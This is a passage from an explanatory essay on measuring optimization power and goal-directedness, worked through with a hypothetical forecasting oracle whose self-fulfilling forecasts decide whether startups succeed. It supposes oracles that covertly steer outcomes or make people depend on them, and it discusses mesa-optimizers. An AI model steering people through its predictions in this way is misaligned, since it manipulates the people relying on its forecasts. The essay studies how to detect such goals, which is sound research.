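Some measure of simplicity is hard to avoid, however. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that any measure of goals needs a defence against the trivial result that every pattern of behaviour maximizes some utility function made to fit it. One defence is to penalize complicated utility functions. The paper's own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, instead defines the goal over variables other than the system's own actions.

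Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use sampling instead of description lengths. They ask how much more likely a pattern of behaviour is when a system acts almost optimally for a randomly chosen reward function than when it acts at random. They use sparse rewards, which give value to only a few situations, as a stand-in for simple goals. In tests on randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions, a classifier learned to tell optimal behaviour from random behaviour, mostly by whether the system stayed put or kept moving to new states.

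This works in environments where one move affects which moves are available later. It fails for the 20 founders, whose cases are separate. A random reward for each founder is as likely to favour failure as success, so every pattern of picks is equally likely under the sampling, whether the rewards are sparse or not. The ratio is therefore 1 for every pattern, including 20 successes in a row. To score that record higher, the sampling would have to treat success as the same thing for every founder, which again means deciding which goals are simple.

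### Counting how much better an outcome is

An ordering also ignores how far apart outcomes are. If the three self-consistent forecasts are equally likely, announcing 0.1 scores 0 bits, 0.8 scores 0.58 and 0.9 scores 1.58. Moving from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the founder's chance of success by 70 percentage points and the score by 0.58 bits, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the chance by only 10 points but the score by a whole bit. Several later proposals therefore replace the ordering with a utility function, which measures how much better one outcome is than another.

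Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) defines optimizing as making the world easier to describe in a particular code. The code gives shorter codewords to outcomes that are more likely under a chosen model. If the model makes each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, better outcomes get shorter codewords, so pushing the world towards them shortens its average description. An optimizer should be able to do this from many different starting points, a requirement that the alignment researcher Alex Flint had already included in his own definition.

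If success is worth 1 to the founder and failure 0, the model gives success a probability of 2/3. Describing a success takes 0.58 bits and describing a failure takes 1.58, so the average is 0.68 bits when the forecast is 0.9 and 1.48 when it is 0.1. Wentworth splits this average into the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for a different distribution. The entropy is 0.47 bits for both forecasts, so the averages differ only because the divergence does.

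However, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that Wentworth's bits are just units of utility. A forecast of 0.9 saves 0.8 bits compared with 0.1, which is the difference in expected utility. If success were worth 10 instead of 1, the same forecast would save 8 bits. Since multiplying every utility by 10 doesn't change what an agent prefers, these bits can't measure how much optimization took place.

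A follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), uses six conditions to test whether any measure could do better. The score should change smoothly, and it should stay the same if all the utilities are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added. It should be zero when expected utility doesn't change, and higher when expected utility is higher. The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its outcomes. The post proves that the only measures that meet all six conditions are the gain in expected utility, in some choice of units. This is discouraging for anyone hoping for a new quantity comparable to information.

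Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the conditions. To see how it fails one of them, suppose the only outcomes are success and failure, and take the baseline forecast of 0.4 as the default chance of success. A success then scores 1.32 bits and a failure scores 0. If the oracle announces nothing informative, the average score is still 0.53 bits, although the oracle has done nothing. If it announces 0.1 and ruins the founder's chances, the average is still 0.13 bits.

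The same post describes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, that drops only the condition about averages. It measures optimization as the smallest change to the default distribution, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would give at least as much expected utility as was achieved. If expected utility has fallen, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change that would restore the lost utility.

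| Announcement | Chance of success | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged | Wentworth's bits saved, if success is worth 1 | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | −0.3 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.06 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.19 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

Garrabrant's measure gives sensible signs and doesn't depend on the units of utility, but it still needs a default and a utility function. *Optimisation Measures* leaves open how a score should add up over independent events, the problem that earlier made 15 successes look like 15 bits.

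*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) scores the system that produces results rather than any single result. It starts with a set of valid results that has a low probability δ under the baseline. If the system reaches that set with probability P, its score is P/δ − 1. For example, if the set is "success for at least 15 founders", δ is about 0.021. A random picker then scores 0, even if it once reaches the set by luck. An oracle that reaches the set half the time scores about 23, and one that always reaches it scores about 47. The measure still requires someone to decide which results are valid.

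*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats an optimizer as a function that takes an amount of power, a value function and a prior distribution over states of the world. At zero power the function returns the prior, and as power increases it returns distributions more concentrated on high-value states. An investigator with a record of picks has to infer the inputs from that record, and different inputs can explain the same one. Fifteen successes among 20 founders could come from a weak optimizer that favours all 20 or from a strong one that favours those 15 and opposes the other five.

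One way around this is to avoid naming the system's goal. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes scoring a system by how well it tends to acquire things that serve almost any goal, such as energy. By that standard, an oracle might score highly if its picks made people depend on it more. But an oracle that always favoured the founders and gained nothing for itself would score close to zero, however consistently it steered their companies.

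### Reading a high score

Suppose the oracle follows the baseline rule and announces 0.1 to all 20 founders. If we treat the two stable forecasts as equally likely and rank outcomes by "more failures are better", it gets 20 bits and a net score of 16. An oracle aiming for success would get the same scores for the opposite picks. Yet nobody wanted the startups to fail. The designers chose the rule to avoid having preferences, and the failures came from the investors' reactions and a starting point of 0.4.

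The achieved score falls to 6.4 bits with basins as the baseline, because 0.1 is then expected four times in five, and to 0 with repeated updating from 0.4 as the baseline. The high score was correct for the first baseline, since picks by lot would almost never produce such a record. It showed a strong regularity that takes few words to describe, but it didn't show whether a preference or the shape of the reaction function had caused it.

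Yudkowsky accepts a limit of this kind. A coin that always lands heads scores as highly as any optimizer, but nobody needs to suppose that it wants heads, because "it always lands heads" describes it just as well. He therefore adds a second condition, that something should be treated as an optimizer only if there is no better description of it that leaves out optimization.

Varying the questions can at least rule out some orderings. The highest-number rule and the preferred-outcome rule both score 20 bits if all 20 founders ask about success. If ten of them ask about failure instead, the preferred-outcome rule still scores 20 bits, but the highest-number rule produces only ten successes and scores 0.77 bits. The highest-number rule still scores 20 bits under an ordering that ranks larger printed numbers as better.

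A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay objects that the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached works like a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if no optimizer is at work. Evidence for an optimizer depends just as much on what an optimizer would have done. An oracle that followed the preferred-outcome rule would pick success every time, so a record of 15 out of 20 rules it out, even though that record scores 5.6 bits.

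A low score is no more conclusive than a high one. If the oracle favours the founders on a private list, its picks look random to anyone who hasn't seen the list, and describing the ordering that would reveal the preference takes as many bits as the ordering adds to the score. An investigator who found the list beforehand could describe the same ordering in few bits and get a high net score from the same picks.

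## Finding where the optimization takes place

When 20 founders in a row hear a forecast of 0.1, something has narrowed the range of outcomes for their companies, but the oracle may not be the cause. Under the baseline rule, investors' reactions cause most of the narrowing. To judge whether an oracle steers outcomes, we have to find the process that removes the other possibilities.

### Selection without anyone selecting

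In *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published after his death, Price (1995) looked for what natural selection has in common with picking the good apples out of a dozen. He considered a set of items, each present in some amount and with some measurable property. He defines a process as selecting on that property if the amounts left afterwards are non-randomly related to it.

The definition deliberately leaves out preferences and decisions, so burial counts as selecting for teeth, which survive it better than most bones do. A random draw is not selection, and Price remarks that any housewife would agree if she learned that her "Selected Eggs" had been picked at random.

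Price's amounts can also be probabilities, which lets us apply his definition to forecasts. Suppose each of the founder's three self-consistent forecasts starts with a probability of 1/3, so that the average forecast is 0.6. The random rule leaves these probabilities as they are and selects nothing. Training with a stop-gradient from a random starting point changes them to 0.8 for the forecast of 0.1, zero for 0.8 and 0.2 for 0.9. It has multiplied them by 2.4, 0 and 0.6. According to Price's formula, the change in the average equals the covariance between the multipliers and the forecasts, divided by the average multiplier, which here is 1:

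(2.4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9)/3 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.34.

The average forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.26 because of the size of the basins. In Price's sense, this training selects against high forecasts and therefore against the founder, although nobody involved prefers low ones.

Price also distinguishes the property that drives a selection from properties that come along with it. A prospector who collects rocks because he can see gold in them will also collect silver if the two metals occur together, even if he can't recognize silver. In the same way, grading an oracle for accuracy can favour success if success is the more predictable outcome.

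Neither a high score for optimization power nor selection in Price's sense shows whether an oracle has a preference or just happened to start in a large basin. Telling the two apart requires a closer look at how each process works.

### Many candidates or a single path

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divides optimization into two types by how a process deals with the alternatives. He uses "selection" more narrowly than Price does. A selection process generates candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps one, and only the final choice matters. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries possible solutions one after another and eventually outputs one.

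A control process acts along one path and can't go back to try another. A heat-seeking missile, for example, corrects its course as it receives sensor readings, but it flies only once, and every correction affects where it can go next.

An oracle with a good model of the investors can use selection, testing forecasts in the model and publishing only the one it keeps. An oracle without such a model has to publish a forecast, see what happens and publish another. Real investors read each of these forecasts, and their reactions affect the founder.

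The distinction between selection and control partly explains why optimization power is hard to measure. A selection process has explicit alternatives, so an observer can count them, as with the three forecasts on the oracle's list. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to imagine the alternatives before estimating how few of them would have done at least as well.

Demski considers defining control by whether earlier choices change what is possible later, but he finds that the multi-armed bandit problem doesn't fit. In this problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler's choices don't change the machines, yet Demski still calls this control because every pull wins or loses real money. An oracle that gave some founders a forecast of 0.1 and others 0.9 to learn what followed would be in the gambler's position. It would gain useful data,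 but some founders would lose their companies.

Demski also compares several objects by how much they resemble agents:

- A bottle cap does its job well but has no meaningful sensors or moving parts.
- A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it drifts.
- A plant works like a very complicated thermostat, with no apparent place inside it where a target is written down.
- A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and still calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives.
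- A chess program is a controller, since every move in a game counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones.

He thinks things start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program. An oracle might therefore resemble an agent without comparing two forecasts.

When a controller contains a search, either can succeed without the other. Suppose an oracle searches its model, finds the forecast 0.9 and publishes it, but the real investors never read it. The search succeeded, but the founder's chance of success is still 0.4.

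Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, agrees that the distinction is useful but thinks a different one matters more. In a comment on Demski's essay, he separates internal optimization, which is search, from external optimization, which is behaving as if optimizing something, whatever the mechanism, and he treats the first as a special case of the second. Another reader objects that a search relies on a model, and if the model is wrong, the search may not optimize anything outside the machine. Shimi replies that the search still reliably moves the computer's own memory towards an answer. His claim then holds only if the system being optimized is the computer itself, which excludes the founder.

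Demski ends up close to Shimi's position. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same object, from the inside and from the outside, and admits he is still somewhat confused about the subject.

### The founder and the oracle as one system

Shimi takes his idea of external optimization from a definition that Flint proposed in 2020. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, called its basin, and continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way.

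One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size. Billiard balls rolling around a table don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because a drop of water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

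To see whether the founder and the oracle qualify, suppose the oracle gives the same forecast to a large batch of similar founders each year, then uses that batch's success rate as the next year's forecast. This spreads the baseline rule's updating over several years. The forecast starts at 0.40, falls to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14 over the next four years, and is within half a percentage point of 0.10 by the eighth year.

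Now suppose that in the fifth year a clerk types the wrong number.

| Year | No mistake | Clerk types 0.60 | Clerk types 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Eventually | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The forecast recovers unless the mistake takes it past the threshold of 0.8, but recovery can be slow. If the clerk typed 0.79, the forecast would need 22 more years to get back to 0.14.

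The founders, investors and oracle together therefore meet Flint's definition. Their target is a single number, 0.10, and its basin covers four-fifths of the possible forecasts. Yet the oracle doesn't contain that number, only an instruction to use last year's success rate. The investors aren't aiming for 0.10 either, since each just reacts to the latest forecast.

Flint thinks there is often no answer to which part of a system is doing the optimizing, and compares the question to asking whether the star or the planet is doing the orbiting. This seems true of the oracle and its investors. Nothing would move the oracle's forecast down to 0.10 without the investors' reactions, and they would keep reacting to the same forecast if the oracle didn't update it each year.

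To distinguish such a system from one that contains something like an agent, Flint asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. A robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley might push it to the top if someone reversed one sign in its code, whereas a ball that rolls down by itself has no such sign to reverse.

The oracle that uses last year's success rate is like the rolling ball. Its forecasts would rise from 0.40 to 0.90 only if someone changed how the investors behave. An oracle that follows the highest-number rule is more like the robot. If a programmer replaces "largest" with "smallest", the oracle announces 0.1 instead of 0.9 and is just as reliable as before.

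One objection to Flint's definition is that it is too broad. Runaway global warming would also qualify, since it would continue towards high temperatures after a small disturbance, yet preventing it is very different from dealing with a capable machine. The definition may also be too narrow. A reader commenting on *Selection vs Control* points out that a program can find the best value of a function by algebra, without improving an estimate step by step. An oracle that knew the founder's reaction function could solve g(p) = p in the same way, and there would be no current forecast for a clerk to overwrite. Shimi answers that the computer itself still passes from a starting state to a final one, which is true but doesn't explain how the oracle chose among the solutions.

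### Two oracles with the same forecast

Two oracles might both announce 0.1. The copying oracle publishes last year's success rate as its forecast and has settled at 0.1 after several years. The ranking oracle works out all the self-consistent forecasts, compares them and publishes the lowest. A founder who consulted either one now would get the same forecast and have the same chance of success.

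*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The ranking oracle meets this definition because it searches through forecasts and its objective is a low number. The copying oracle doesn't, because it compares no forecasts and contains no objective.

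On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not just on whether its behaviour maximizes something. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for.

The distinction matters for machine learning because a learning algorithm is itself an optimizer. It searches through possible settings of a neural network for ones with low error. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer, and they call the trained network a mesa-optimizer if it runs a search of its own.

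Suppose developers replace the copying oracle with a neural network and retrain it each year on the previous year's results. The training program now meets the definition, but the network doesn't necessarily meet it. As with a stop-gradient, this training doesn't rank the self-consistent forecasts, so it doesn't optimize the choice among them.

*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* models an oracle as a game between two players, one choosing the forecast p and the other choosing the oracle's belief q about the event. The forecasting player scores best when p matches q, and the believing player scores best when q matches g(p). The game is in equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing its number alone, exactly when p = q = g(p), so each self-consistent forecast is an equilibrium. Both players optimize, but neither would gain from moving both numbers from 0.1 to 0.9.

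If the founder's prospects depend only on the number she hears, a definition needs some reason to require search. One of Hubinger's co-authors offers one in the discussion of Demski's essay. He argues that in very different circumstances, a system that searches will still choose something that scores high on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He has little confidence in this argument. He and his co-authors would have preferred a definition based on behaviour alone, because behaviour is what causes harm, but they couldn't find one.

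The two oracles show why he might hesitate. Suppose the investors change, and the stable forecasts become 0.2 and 0.7, with a threshold at 0.5 between them. The ranking oracle switches to 0.2 at once. The copying oracle, which was at 0.1, climbs to 0.2 over the following years, so it also adapts without any search. The two would end up at different forecasts only if the copying oracle had been above the threshold when the investors changed. From 0.6, for instance, it would go to 0.7, while the ranking oracle would still choose 0.2.

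Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. They are ultimately worried about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

In practice, nobody can tell whether a trained network searches simply by reading it, as they could with the ranking oracle's program. The undated research page *Defining optimization* treats the definition of optimization as an unsolved problem and warns that even a formal definition might not settle actual cases. It therefore also calls for methods for detecting optimization, which may have to rely on approximations.

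### When an oracle foresees its own updates

The copying oracle is harder to distinguish from one that searches if it can predict what will happen to itself. Demski discussed this problem with another writer, Maxwell, in 2019, after publishing a story about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic.

Maxwell argued that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would treat itself as another object in the world and couldn't take into account a forecast it was still computing. Demski agreed that it matters a great deal whether a system explicitly searches for a self-fulfilling forecast, but he thought some cases fall between systems that do and systems that don't.

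His example was a person who often asks the machine what he will do next and then tends to do it. His behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next forecasts make him more regular still. Together they carry out an optimization that finds a self-consistent forecast, although neither searches for one.

Demski then supposed that the machine could predict some of this process. It would "jump ahead" and announce a forecast closer to the one where the process would end. More of the movement towards a self-consistent forecast would then happen inside the machine, and less in the world. He added that this isn't formally the same as an internal search, because such a haphazard process gives much weaker guarantees of finding a self-consistent forecast.

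Maxwell (2019) took up the point in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* and credited Demski with it. He described how a machine could reach a self-consistent forecast simply because its operators kept asking the same question and it considered its previous answer each time. Two machines that knew nothing about themselves could do the same if each learned what the other had predicted.

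Maxwell also described how it could happen within a single calculation. To predict the future, the machine simulates itself making a prediction, and the simulated machine does the same, and so on until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes. In the founder's case, a crashed copy produces no forecast, so the copy above it predicts the baseline chance of 0.40. The next copy up predicts the chance if the founder hears 0.40, which is 0.31. The copies above that one predict 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14.

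These are the numbers that the copying oracle announced over its first five years. In the nested version, the founder hears only the last of them, and no earlier batch of founders is subjected to the others. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* makes the same point about methods in general, saying there is "no strict divide" between an oracle's internal reasoning and the procedure that trains it, because either could run the same algorithm.

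The nested simulations contain the whole movement towards 0.1, but they never compare 0.1 with 0.9. Each copy only computes what would follow from the forecast of the copy below. So it isn't enough to ask whether the movement happened inside the oracle.

### Finding self-consistent forecasts and ranking them

An oracle can search for self-consistent forecasts without preferring any of them. Suppose it checks every forecast from 0 to 1, finds that 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent, and picks one at random. It meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since it searches for forecasts that minimize the gap between p and g(p). But the gap is zero for all three, so this objective can't favour success or failure. We therefore can't tell whether such an oracle steers the founder's company just from knowing that it is an optimizer.

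An oracle that maximizes its score also ranks forecasts, but without looking for self-consistent ones. For the founder, it announces 0 or 1.

| How the oracle arrives at a forecast | Searches for self-consistency? | Ranks forecasts by something else? | Forecast for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses last year's success rate | No | No | 0.1, after some years |
| Lists the self-consistent forecasts and draws by lot | Yes | No | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 |
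| Lists them and publishes the largest | Yes | Yes, by size | 0.9 |
| Minimizes expected squared error over all forecasts | No | Yes, by expected error | 0 or 1 |

A search may stop at the first solution it finds, in which case the order of the search determines which forecast is selected. Bisection, a standard way of solving equations, starts in the middle of the range. If the founder hears 0.5, her chance of success is 0.42, below the forecast, so there must be a self-consistent forecast in the lower half. The program discards the upper half, tries 0.25, and continues this way until it converges on 0.1. A program that checked forecasts one at a time from 1 downwards would stop at 0.9. Neither program compares two self-consistent forecasts, and a programmer would probably choose between the programs based on speed.

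A search can also introduce a ranking that nobody intended. In a reply to a reader, Maxwell imagines a machine that generates many stories about the future and discards the implausible ones. If the machine treats another forecaster as very reliable, it will keep only the stories in which that forecaster's prediction comes true. So far the machine has selected only for self-consistency.

But suppose the machine then keeps the most probable story, and the founder's three self-consistent forecasts were equally plausible at the start. Success after a forecast of 0.9 and failure after a forecast of 0.1 each have a probability of 0.9. Success after a forecast of 0.8 has a probability of only 0.8, so the machine drops that story. It has applied the lowest-uncertainty rule, although its designers only asked for a plausible story.

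Someone with access to the program can test whether it ranks the self-consistent forecasts or stops at the first one it finds. If it checks forecasts from 1 downwards and publishes 0.9, they can make it check from 0 upwards instead. A program that ranks forecasts by size will still publish 0.9, while one that stops at the first self-consistent forecast will now publish 0.1.

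## Asking whether a goal predicts the picks better than a mechanism does

Only someone with access to a program can make it check forecasts in a different order, and most people who consult an oracle see only what it announces. They can still ask which description best predicts the announcements. If "it favours success" predicts the next pick better than any mechanical rule they can think of, they have some reason to say that the oracle has a goal, however it works internally.

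### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. An opponent who takes the design stance deduces the move from how the program works, assuming that nothing breaks. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to the machine's actual state. This is mostly useful when something has gone wrong, and Coyne's *Intentional systems* (2023) gives the example of wet matches that won't light. Taking the intentional stance means treating the computer as trying to win and as knowing the position, then looking for the move a rational player would make. Only the intentional stance is practical against a good program.

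A founder could predict the oracle in the same ways. She could read its code or trace the currents in its circuits. She could also suppose that it favours success and knows how investors react, and so expect it to announce 0.9. On Dennett's view, the oracle is an intentional system if this last method works, but only in relation to someone trying to predict it.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) contrasts two views of belief. A realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter of fact that outsiders can make good guesses about. An interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent. Dennett accepts part of each view. He holds that there are objective facts about which beliefs and desires predict a person's behaviour, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see them.

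He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A human overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband to bring home some wine, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with a man and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but they can't understand how the human did it with so little information. They have missed a pattern that would have held whichever route the husband took.

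Dennett also considers the objection that this would make everything an agent. We could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He replies that this gains us nothing, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and some computers, though, the intentional stance gives us predictions that we couldn't make in practice by any other method.

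The baseline rule raises the same worry, since a critic could say that an oracle that keeps announcing 0.1 wants startups to fail. Attributing this goal to the oracle doesn't help the programmer who wrote the rule predict its announcements, just as attributing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do. But a founder who has never seen the rule may find that the goal is the best predictor she has.

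In a later essay, "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, even with the exceptions included. This resembles Yudkowsky's test of whether stating a goal saves more bits than are needed to state it. Dennett accepts that two observers may describe the same data differently, one with a simpler pattern and more exceptions, and that there may be no fact about which of them is right.

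### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device description states directly which output follows each input. An agent description states a goal and derives the outputs from what would achieve it. The observer gives each kind of description a starting probability of 1/2 and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | picks) = P(picks | agent) / [P(picks | agent) + P(picks | device)].

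Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many particular descriptions. One option is to give a description that takes L bits to state a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that simpler descriptions count for more.

Suppose ten founders with Heitzig's reaction function consult the oracle, and it announces one of the two stable forecasts to each. Six founders have a baseline forecast of 0.85, which repeated updating raises to 0.9. The other four have a baseline of 0.4, which repeated updating lowers to 0.1. An oracle that favours success should announce 0.9 to all ten, and this one does. Suppose also that the oracle departs from the correct description, whether goal or mechanism, 10% of the time.

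| Description | Probability of each pick, six founders | Probability of each pick, four founders | Probability of all ten picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Follows the baseline rule | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000053 |

The six founders provide no evidence, because both descriptions predict the same forecast for them. Each of the other four favours the goal by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, so together they favour it by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

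The goal may take longer to state than the baseline rule, since the investigator has to define success. If it takes 10 bits more, its starting weight is 1,024 times smaller. The odds are then about 6.4 to 1 in its favour, or a probability of about 86% if these are the only two candidates. One more founder of the informative kind who hears 0.9 would raise the odds to 58 to 1. If one of the original four had heard 0.1 instead, the odds would be about 13 to 1 against the goal.

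The result depends on the assumed error rate as well as on the picks. With an error rate of 20%, each informative pick favours the goal by only 4 to 1, and after the 10-bit penalty the odds are 4 to 1 against it. An investigator who doesn't know the error rate could average over all values from 0 to 1, as Orseau and colleagues do in their basic model of an agent. If we do this for both descriptions, the evidence favours the goal by 210 to 1 instead of 6,561 to 1, and after the penalty the odds favour the baseline rule by nearly 5 to 1. Averaging helps the baseline rule because it includes error rates around 40%, at which the rule would often miss four picks out of ten.

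The calculation also covers only the descriptions someone thought to include. For instance, if all ten founders asked about success, the highest-number rule predicts the picks exactly as well as the goal does.

A deeper difficulty in separating goals from mechanisms is that any computable goal can be rewritten as a mechanism, a program that works out what would achieve the goal and then does it. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the list of devices includes every possible program, it includes this one. The agent description's advantage over the best device can then be no larger than the description length of the general method for turning goals into actions, however many picks the investigator collects.

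They suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. Almost everything may then look like an agent if agents' planning time isn't penalized too, so they also propose an adjustment, such as doubling a goal's penalty in bits. Adjustments of this size can change the result. In our example, raising the goal's penalty from 10 bits to 20 would make the odds 160 to 1 against the goal.

### Paths through a small grid

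Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules even without errors. They then made the triangle follow various paths and compared how well each kind of description fitted. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable under the better-fitting description.

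| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, at 92% |

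The slow path to a balloon still favours the agent description by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would probably not have reached it. The path that changes direction favours the agent description only because this version of the model allowed goals to change. With a fixed goal, the agent's figure rises to 92.1 and the device description fits better. An investigator who assumed that an oracle always favours the same thing could likewise mistake a change of goal for a mechanism.

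The method has to divide all the probability between the two descriptions, even though neither fits the random moves well. The experimenters also chose the paths with four goals and simple devices in mind. The results therefore show that the calculation agrees with intuition in clear cases, but they don't show that it can find an unknown goal in a trained system.

A system can count as an agent here without comparing alternatives. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is a short description. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, require internal search before they call a system an optimizer.

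A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The oracle that republishes last year's success rate is also borderline while its forecasts stay close to 0.1. But after a clerk typed 0.85, its forecasts drifted up to 0.9. We would expect that if the oracle publishes last year's figure, but not if it tries to keep the forecast at 0.1.

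### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also builds on Dennett, but it compares the goal with chance instead of with a mechanism. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a goal improves predictions over a uniformly random guess.

The calculation needs a decision, a utility function and the expected utility of each option. Suppose the oracle chooses between announcing 0.1 and announcing 0.9, success has a utility of 1, and failure has a utility of 0. The expected utilities of the two options are then 0.1 and 0.9.

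Next, we need to know what the goal predicts. Supposing that the oracle always takes the best option would disqualify anything that makes mistakes. MEG instead considers every average utility that the oracle could achieve, and for each one finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single choice, the resulting probability of option d is

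p(d) = exp(β u(d)) / Σ exp(β u(d′)),

where u(d) is the option's expected utility and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the oracle pursues the goal. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more often.

The last step is to choose the β that best predicts the actual picks and subtract the score of a random guess. If there are n options, then

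MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(d) − ln(1/n)],

with the average taken over the oracle's actual picks. Because it uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

If the oracle picks success 80% of the time, the best β is about 1.73, which makes the predicted share 80% too. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.500. For a random guess, it is ln 0.5, or −0.693. MEG is the difference, 0.193 nats.

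| How often the oracle picks success | Best β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | 0.693 |
| 20% | −1.73 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.73 | 0.193 |
| Always | ∞ | 0.693 |

In the top row, an oracle that always picks the worst outcome gets the same score as one that always picks the best, because β can be negative. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defends this in a footnote by saying that the measure is about how likely the result is to be an accident. The paper also offers a signed version, in which the score is negative if the system does worse than random. Under that version, an oracle that always announced 0.1 would score −0.693 for the goal of success.

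MEG doesn't account for rival mechanisms, so an oracle that follows the baseline rule scores the full 0.693 nats per founder if every founder has a baseline of 0.4. Founders with different baselines are more informative. For the ten founders above, the baseline rule would pick success six times and score 0.020 nats per founder, while an oracle that always favoured success would score 0.693.

MEG avoids some problems with the measures of optimization discussed earlier. Multiplying every utility by 10 doesn't change MEG, because the best β becomes ten times smaller. If the picks can't affect the utility, as when investors never read the forecasts, MEG is zero.

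### When the goal is unknown

An investigator who doesn't know the goal can calculate MEG for several candidate utility functions and take the highest. More generally, the investigator can choose some variables and consider every utility function that depends on them. If the only variable is whether the startup succeeds, a utility function can only favour success, favour failure or be indifferent. The unsigned measure gives the same score to favouring success and favouring failure, so it can show that the picks track the startup's outcome, but not in which direction.

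Adding variables makes it easier to find a goal that fits. Suppose half the founders ask about success and half about failure, and the oracle follows the highest-number rule. It picks success half the time, so its MEG for success is zero. But if utility may also depend on the question, then the goal "whatever the founder asked about should happen" fits every pick, and the score is 0.693. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* deliberately allows such variables, because a system that follows instructions has goals that depend on its instructions. The baseline rule also gets the maximum score if utility may depend on each founder's baseline.

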